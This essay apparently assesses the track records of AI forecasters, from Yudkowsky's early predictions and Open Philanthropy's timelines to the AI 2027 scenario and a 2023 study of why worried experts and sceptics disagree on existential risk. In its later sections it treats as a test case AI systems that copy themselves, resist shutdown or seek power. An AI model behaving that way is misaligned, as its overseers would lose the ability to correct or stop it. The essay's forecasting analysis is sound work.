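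Mistakes carry over in the same way. If someone predicted change that was too slow because they assumed that the world changes slowly, we should doubt their other forecasts that depend on that assumption. Overconfidence probably affects more of a person's forecasts, because someone who claims near-certainty too often on one subject may well do it on others. That is a reason to move all their probabilities towards the middle, but it doesn't make their arguments worse.

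### Yudkowsky's early confidence

In 2022, Yudkowsky said publicly that misaligned AI, meaning AI with goals its makers did not intend, was almost certain to kill everyone. Garfinkel (2022), in *On Deference and Yudkowsky’s AI Risk Estimates*, argued that readers should give Yudkowsky's estimate no more weight than the estimate of any other smart person who had thought about the subject for a long time. He did not try to prove Yudkowsky wrong. Garfinkel's own estimate of the risk this century was a low to middle single-digit percentage.

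Two of his examples are forecasts with dates, and both failed. In 1999, when he was about 20, Yudkowsky expected transformative nanotechnology by 2010 and thought it would lead to human extinction by default. In 2001, he expected his own small team to build an AI that would surpass people between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010.

The next example is a 2008 debate with Robin Hanson. Yudkowsky imagined a small team finding some deep insights, working in a basement for a while and producing an AI that could reprogram itself. It would then improve extremely quickly, without needing much computing power. One of his reasons was that a person's genome fits in less than a gigabyte. Garfinkel accepts that this might limit how long a program for human-level intelligence has to be, perhaps to around ten million lines. But a short program can still need an enormous amount of computing power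 to train, so the size of the genome doesn't show that a small team could do without it. Anyone could have spotted that gap in 2008, and Hanson was arguing at the time that Yudkowsky underrated computing power and data. (Hanson also praised Cyc, a project that now looks like a dead end.)

Garfinkel's most important example is Yudkowsky's recollection that he put the chance of catastrophe at around 50% in the early 2010s. Garfinkel thinks Yudkowsky's arguments at the time suggested a real risk but had too many gaps to support such a high figure. They usually started from the premise that AI would go very suddenly from modest to overwhelming ability, and many researchers have since become less convinced of this. To see why the premise matters, suppose someone thought a sudden jump was 60% likely, and that catastrophe was 60% likely if it happened. The jump would account for only a 36% chance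 of catastrophe, so the other 14 percentage points would have to come from scenarios without one.

One critic replied that the argument did not depend on a jump taking days, because one that took four years could be just as dangerous. That may be right, but someone should have argued for the slower version at the time. It is harder to say how far Yudkowsky should have anticipated objections that others published later. He could not have answered them under the knowledge standard, but the diligence standard would expect anyone claiming even odds of human extinction to have looked for them, so his 50% estimate deserves a fair mark at best.

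#### Selective examples

Garfinkel said that he had cherry-picked the examples in his post and that a full review would make Yudkowsky look better. He later explained that he had read a lot of old material, formed a bad impression and written down the first cases that came to mind. He also admitted that the post did too little to support its main claim about how much to defer to Yudkowsky, and that he might drop the example about arguments for how rational agents must behave.

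Like the lists of failed AI predictions from the 1960s, a list made this way can show that someone has made overconfident forecasts, but not how often. Critics said they could write a similar post about any leading figure in the field, and one compared the nanotechnology forecast to a bad high school essay. Garfinkel answered that few teenagers decide a technology will soon kill everyone and then start an organisation to deal with it. He also defended using old examples, since nobody can yet tell how well newer arguments will hold up.

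He is right that Yudkowsky's nanotechnology forecast matters. Like Yudkowsky's later forecast about AI, it predicted that a new technology would soon cause extinction by default. But Yudkowsky disowned his early opinions long ago, and his case about AI relies on arguments about goals that have nothing to do with nanotechnology. The old forecast is a reason to discount his certainty, but his arguments still need to be examined.

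#### Originality and calibration

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, objected to Garfinkel's conclusion for a different reason. He thought that people who open up new subjects always have mixed records, and that quieter researchers look better only because they have made few big claims. He agreed that Yudkowsky was overconfident, but proposed correcting for that and still giving Yudkowsky's worldview a lot of weight.

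Ngo worked through an example. Suppose that the value of funding an organisation depends on whether a few of Yudkowsky's central claims are right. Yudkowsky gives them 90% and everyone else gives them 10%. A funder cuts Yudkowsky's figure in half, to 45%, and gives it 30% of the weight:

$$0.3 \times 0.45 + 0.7 \times 0.10 \approx 0.21$$

The funder who ignores Yudkowsky uses 10%, so the two estimates differ by a factor of about two. Ngo thought this difference was small compared with the other uncertainties a funder in this field faces.

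Another commenter replied with a case in which the probability matters. If AI is 99.99% certain to kill everyone, preventing an extinction-level pandemic helps in only one future in 10,000. If the risk from AI is below 50%, preventing the pandemic helps in more than half of futures. A funder choosing between AI safety and pandemic prevention therefore needs an accurate estimate of AI risk as well as a good list of ideas.

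Garfinkel made the same distinction. He suggested that the first person to take an idea seriously may have been early because they were too confident, and may also be too attached to it. Like him, I would not ask the earliest supporter of a theory about the origin of COVID-19 for the most reliable estimate of its probability.

A reader can therefore rely on Yudkowsky more for deciding which dangers to study than for deciding how likely they are.

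### Open Philanthropy's long timelines

In 2025, Yudkowsky accused Open Philanthropy and the effective altruism movement around it, which tries to use evidence to do the most good, of holding badly reasoned views about AI and letting those views control funding. His two main examples were Cotra's 2020 report, whose median was about thirty years away, and a report by Joe Carlsmith that put the risk of catastrophe at roughly 5%. He said the reasoning available when they appeared was enough to show that both were mistaken, and he asked insiders for evidence that people who disagreed with those views had ever controlled substantial amounts of money.

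Several people who had worked there replied. One said that many staff had expected AI sooner than Cotra's median and thought the risk was above 10%. This person's impression was that most of the AI safety funding had gone to work aimed at those more dangerous futures. Another had helped build Tom Davidson's model, which pointed to faster progress. Open Philanthropy published it two months after ChatGPT came out, but the basic model had existed since December 2021, so the organisation had not simply changed its mind when everyone else did.

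Other defenders compared Open Philanthropy with its contemporaries. Cotra had expected a billion-dollar training run by 2025, while the superforecasters in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, two years after her report, expected the largest run of 2024 to cost $35 million. Yudkowsky's dates were not obviously better. In 2017 he bet at even odds that AI would kill everyone by January 1, 2030, but in December 2022 he guessed that human-level AI would still take "surprisingly long".

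Yudkowsky answered that his real position had been that nobody knew, and that saying so is better than publishing a wrong number. That position is respectable and much like John Pierce's in 1961. But a funder has to decide how much to spend on work that is useful only if AI comes soon, and "nobody knows" doesn't help with that. Cotra's distribution, with about a 15% chance by 2036, did help, even though she had underestimated the speed of algorithmic progress.

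Yudkowsky made a better point about how people used her model. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who later worked at OpenAI, had changed the inputs to ones he found more plausible and got a median of about 2030. Yudkowsky asked what use a method was if it gave 2030 or 2050 depending on who was using it. Kokotajlo replied that working with the model had changed his views, and that he hadn't fitted the model to views he already held. They can both be right. A model like this is useful for finding which input two people disagree about, but a reader shouldn't treat its date as independent evidence.

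Carlsmith's 5% is an estimate of harm, so it should be graded separately. Yudkowsky accused him of the "multiple stage fallacy", which means dividing an event into many steps, giving each a moderate probability and multiplying these to get a small one. Six steps at 60% each come to about 5%. The multiplication is valid if each probability is conditional on the earlier steps having happened, and if no other route leads to the same result. A critic therefore has to show which probability is too low or which route is missing. Faster progress since 2020 counts against Cotra's date but does not show that Carlsmith's estimate was too low.

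The part of the charge about money is a question of fact. Memories are poor evidence for it, because Yudkowsky's institute had sought funding from Open Philanthropy and the people defending Open Philanthropy's record had worked there. One commenter also recalled a private talk in 2018 at which people close to Open Philanthropy took short timelines seriously but asked the audience to keep this confidential. If this is right, its public reports are an incomplete guide to what it believed. The grants would be better evidence. A judge could list those made before ChatGPT and count how many made sense only if AI was likely to arrive soon.

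### Matthews's change of mind

Dylan Matthews went to an effective altruism conference as a journalist in 2015 and was dismayed to find everyone talking about AI. He argued in Vox that the movement was being distracted from global poverty. In *The AI people have been right a lot*, Matthews (2026) calls this an obvious mistake and says he now trusts the people who were worried then "much, much more". He discloses that he works for the organization formerly called Open Philanthropy.

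Matthews's argument is partly about outcomes. Chris Olah, whom he met at the conference, later helped found Anthropic. Amanda Askell shaped the personality of its AI, Claude, and Buck Shlegeris founded a safety research group. But Matthews says he doesn't remember everyone he spoke to, and people naturally remember those who became successful. Askell and Shlegeris had not yet moved into AI safety full-time in 2015. Their careers show that they chose an important field, but not that they forecast it well.

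All three people also benefited from AI improving quickly, so their successes count as little more than one correct forecast. The same circles also produced failures. Anyone who decided in 1999 to trust young futurists with alarming predictions might have believed Yudkowsky about nanotechnology. Matthews himself mentions the poor record of the Extropians, an earlier group of futurists.

Much of his argument still stands. In 2015 he assumed that if AI were so important, computer scientists, banks and insurers would already be preparing for it. He now thinks these groups are worse at prediction than he believed, or less interested in it. He could have made this correction to his reasoning at the time. The diligence standard applies because he was publishing a criticism for other people to rely on. He could have asked whether any insurer had seriously studied the question before treating insurers'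 silence as evidence that AI was less important.

Matthews's trust in particular forecasters is also reasonable where they have a record. He names Ajeya Cotra and Peter Wildeford, whose forecasts at the end of 2024 for AI in 2025 were very accurate, except that they underestimated revenue. But he is too generous when he says that most of the predictions in Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 report *Situational Awareness* turned out right. Aschenbrenner did foresee the scale of investment. He forecast $520 billion for 2026, and Matthews reports $650–700 billion. However, *Situational Awareness a two-year scorecard* (2026) counts three major predictions as on track, one as clearly wrong (that openly available models would fade), and four as open or too early to grade.

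So Matthews has good reason to trust some of these people on capability and timing, and to read the others before dismissing them. He has much less reason to trust them about harm, because none of the events he cites tested their predictions of harm. He seems to partly agree, since his response to a forecast of 30% annual economic growth has moved only from dismissal to "extreme skepticism".

### AI 2027 and its authors' own marks

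*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) tells a month-by-month story in which AI companies automate their own research and build superintelligence by the end of 2027. It has two endings, one more hopeful than the other. Its stated goal is predictive accuracy, and it includes many numbers, which makes it much easier to grade than most warnings about AI.

AI 2027's title is easy to misread. The authors considered 2027 the single most likely year, but their medians were somewhat later. This can happen when a forecast has a long tail of late dates. Someone might give 2027 a 15% chance, more than any other year, and still think AI will probably take longer. The authors added a note about this to the website in November 2025. A judge shouldn't record them as giving 2027 even odds, though they could have prevented the confusion by choosing another title.

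Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress had gone at about 65% of the speed in the story. The story places the jump from automated coding to superintelligence between 21 and 33 months after publication. At 65% of the speed, this becomes:

$$\frac{21}{0.65} \approx 32 \text{ months} \qquad\qquad \frac{33}{0.65} \approx 51 \text{ months}$$

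That would be from late 2027 to mid-2029. They expected it to take a little longer, because growth in computing power and staff would probably slow.

Some of the individual predictions were too fast and others too slow:

| Prediction | Result |
|---|---|
| 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue reaches $18 billion in 2025 | About $20 billion |
| Leading company is 3–9 months ahead of its rivals | 0–2 months |
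| China combines its AI projects by mid-2026 | No sign of it |
| Leading company's annualised revenue reaches $38 billion by September 2026 | About $65 billion |

The last result comes from *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). Todd calls the scenario one of the most accurate forecasts of the period.

People who grade their own predictions tend to be kind, as Kurzweil's assessments showed, but the AI Futures Project (2026) mostly was not when it graded its *AI 2027* scenario. It could have reported 75% or 84% by averaging over individual predictions, but it chose the lower figure instead because seven of the fifteen predictions were about computing power and would have dominated the result. The group also reported an error in one of its own graphs. It counted against itself an estimate of how much AI was speeding up research at the start of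 2025, although it pointed out that the main study on this had not yet come out. Under the knowledge standard, it deserves little blame for that estimate.

*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) raises the estimated speed to 70–90%. This may overstate the improvement, because the authors dropped some older predictions from the calculation, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores, where they had missed on SWE-bench Verified. The authors say their largest error was on public interest in AI, and they suspect they chose a poor way to measure it.

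These forecasters have handled revision well. They moved their dates later during 2025 and then earlier again. According to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median for fully automated coding went from late 2029 to mid-2028 in about three months. That is a large change, but they explained it and had promised to update in both directions.

Two habits deserve more suspicion. Kokotajlo took some encouragement from three methods of estimating the date giving nearly the same answer. But he had chosen the inputs for all three, and the authors admit that they may have unintentionally favoured their existing views, so the agreement is weak evidence. In the same update, they decided that their future forecasts would assume that AI develops as fast as is technically possible, with no government slowing it down, which they had previously left unclear. Stating this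 condition in advance is sensible, but readers should hold them to it and not apply it to their older forecasts.

Under the trust procedure, Kokotajlo and his colleagues deserve a good deal of trust in their forecasts of capability over the next year or two, and somewhat less in their forecasts for later dates. Their record so far doesn't support either ending of AI 2027. The "AI 2027 worldview", as Epoch AI calls it, also includes the claim that automated research will produce a surge in capability and, with it, serious dangers to humanity. Progress at three quarters of the predicted speed is compatible with that claim, but equally compatible with a surge that people manage to control.

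### Present-day sceptics

In April 2025, Arvind Narayanan of Princeton and Sayash Kapoor set out the best-known alternative to this picture in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society. They think it is a mistake to treat AI as something like a separate species, autonomous and potentially superintelligent.

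People often take the theory that AI is a normal technology to mean that AI will soon stop improving. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) tell readers that if disappointment with OpenAI's GPT-5 has made them more sympathetic to the theory, they may have misunderstood it. Narayanan and Kapoor deserve credit for this, because the quality of one model had little to do with their argument and many forecasters would have accepted the support anyway.

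By the same rule, the mathematical breakthroughs of 2026 do not refute them, because their claim is mainly about AI's effect on society. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, says that nothing a company achieves in the laboratory will suddenly put everyone out of work. So far he has been right about employment. But Todd, who thinks human-level AI may be close, also expected most of the economy to carry on as normal for a while, so we can't use this result to decide which of them to trust.

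Narayanan now says that his framework holds unless there is some discontinuity, such as AI systems beginning to improve themselves recursively. That makes his position more reasonable but harder to test, since the people most worried about AI expect exactly such a discontinuity. He could fix this by saying in advance what would count as one, for example whether it would be enough for AI to do most of the research at a leading company and for progress to double in speed. Until he does, a reader can trust him on how slowly institutions adopt new tools but has little to go on about what happens after a discontinuity.

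Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of claims about AI, has been less careful. Todd reports that in July 2025 Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few people to foresee the recent progress in mathematics, and that Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy". Within about fifteen months, AI had solved hundreds of open problems. Marcus's dismissal left no room for doubt, so the error counts heavily against it. A fair judge would still read the whole exchange before grading his reasons, and would grade his other criticisms of AI separately.

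Like him, many others expected slower progress. Of the groups Todd compared, superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts did better, and the heads of AI companies were only slightly too optimistic. Todd himself had given AI a 7% chance of solving a famous open problem in mathematics by the end of 2027. These results should make readers more sceptical of anyone who says that AI is about to stall, especially if they have said it before. But the results are not a reason to believe company leaders about safety, where the leaders have different interests and nobody has yet scored their predictions.

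### Two groups that could not persuade each other

The best evidence on why thoughtful people disagree about the danger comes from *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. Over eight weeks in April and May 2023, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together eleven people who were worried about AI and eleven who were not. The worried participants were experts recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by others in effective altruism. Nine of the eleven sceptics were superforecasters. The organisers chose people who disagreed strongly, so the participants' answers don't show what experts in general believe.

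The question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. This meant human extinction, or a collapse so severe that the population or the economy stayed tiny for at least a million years. The participants read, argued and held video calls, with the typical sceptic spending 80 hours on the project and the typical worried expert 31. These were the median answers:

| | Worried experts | Sceptics |
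|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe by 2100, at the start | 25% | 0.10% |
| Catastrophe by 2100, at the end | 20% | 0.12% |
| AI better than people at nearly all economically relevant thinking by 2100 | 88% | 90% |
| Year AI replaces people as the main force shaping the future | 2045 | 2450 |
| Severe harm from AI within 1,000 years | 40% | 30% |

Even the small change in the worried experts' estimates had little to do with the sceptics. Six of the worried experts lowered their estimates, and three of those said they did so because politicians and the public had started paying attention to AI after GPT-4. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain their disagreement.

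The table shows that the sceptics and the worried experts disagreed about how soon AI would go far beyond human ability, how often AI systems would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone and how well society would respond. They hardly disagreed about capability. Their disagreements arose because the sceptics started from the fact that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried experts started from what happened to other large mammals when humans arrived. The worried experts were also more willing to trust an argument with many steps, while the sceptics wanted to see dangerous behaviour in a real system.

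#### What might change their minds

The participants looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their estimates the most. One of the best questions was whether the evaluator METR or a similar group would find that an AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. The sceptics would become more worried if a group found this. The worried experts would become less worried if no group did, because AI would have improved for years without developing these abilities.

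Even so, the expected effect was small. For a typical pair of participants, learning the answer would narrow the gap from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, or by roughly 5%. Rosenberg and colleagues give an example of what a fairly informative question looks like for each side:

| | Estimate now | If an event with a 20% chance happens | If it does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worried expert | 25% | 6.2% | 29.7% |
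| Sceptic | 1% | 3.4% | 0.4% |

The events would usually differ between the two groups. The worried experts cared most about progress in making AI safe, and the sceptics about lethal technologies and signs of AI seeking power. Neither group expected to learn much from economic growth or most improvements in AI's abilities. Both did care whether people they respected would change their minds.

Since 2023, AI has improved faster than superforecasters expected, which counts against the assumption of slow change, at least for AI. This should make a reader doubt the date of 2450 in particular. It doesn't affect the sceptics' belief that killing every human would be very difficult, since they reached that by other reasoning. In the larger tournament of 2022, participants' short-run accuracy had no consistent link with their views on long-term risk.

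### When equally careful forecasters disagree

A reader who has graded both groups and can't find a difference in quality should first check that the groups are answering the same question. Much of their disagreement concerned the deadline of 2100 and the definition of catastrophe. When the organisers allowed a thousand years and included large falls in population or well-being, the groups' estimates were 40% and 30%. The disagreement is therefore much smaller for someone who cares about the very long run than for someone who cares about this century.

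If a real difference remains, the simplest answer is to divide belief between the two views. A reader who thinks either group is equally likely to have the right picture would take the ordinary average:

$$0.5 \times 20\% + 0.5 \times 0.12\% \approx 10\%$$

The result depends on the weights, but less than one might expect:

| Weight on the worried experts | Chance of catastrophe by 2100 |
|---|---|
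| 50% | 10% |
| 10% | 2.1% |
| 1% | 0.3% |

A reader who gives the worried experts only a tenth of the weight still ends up at 2.1%, more than seventeen times the sceptics' figure. This sensitivity to high estimates is also the method's weakness, because anyone could pull the average up by announcing a very high number. The reader therefore has to set the weights by the quality of the reasoning, before looking at the probabilities, and give almost no weight to people who offer no reasons.

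Averaging the odds instead gives 1.7%. That method makes more sense when two people have looked at the same evidence in similar ways and each has made random errors. These groups disagreed about what kind of evidence to trust, so the ordinary average seems more suitable, although this is debatable.

The exact number matters more for some decisions than for others. One of the sceptics thought that a 1% chance of AI killing most of humanity called for the same policies as a 25% chance, because both were far too high. A reader who agrees can support safety testing without deciding who is right. A funder choosing between AI and pandemics can't avoid that question so easily, and may do better to divide the money than to rely entirely on one group's forecasts.

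Finally, readers can write down now which events would change their minds, and by how much. These events should differ by claim, because a model that copied itself and resisted shutdown in a realistic test would be evidence about harm, while another mathematical proof would mostly be evidence about capability. Most of the questions from 2023 will be resolved by 2030, but the participants' own estimates suggest that the answers will reduce their disagreement only slightly.
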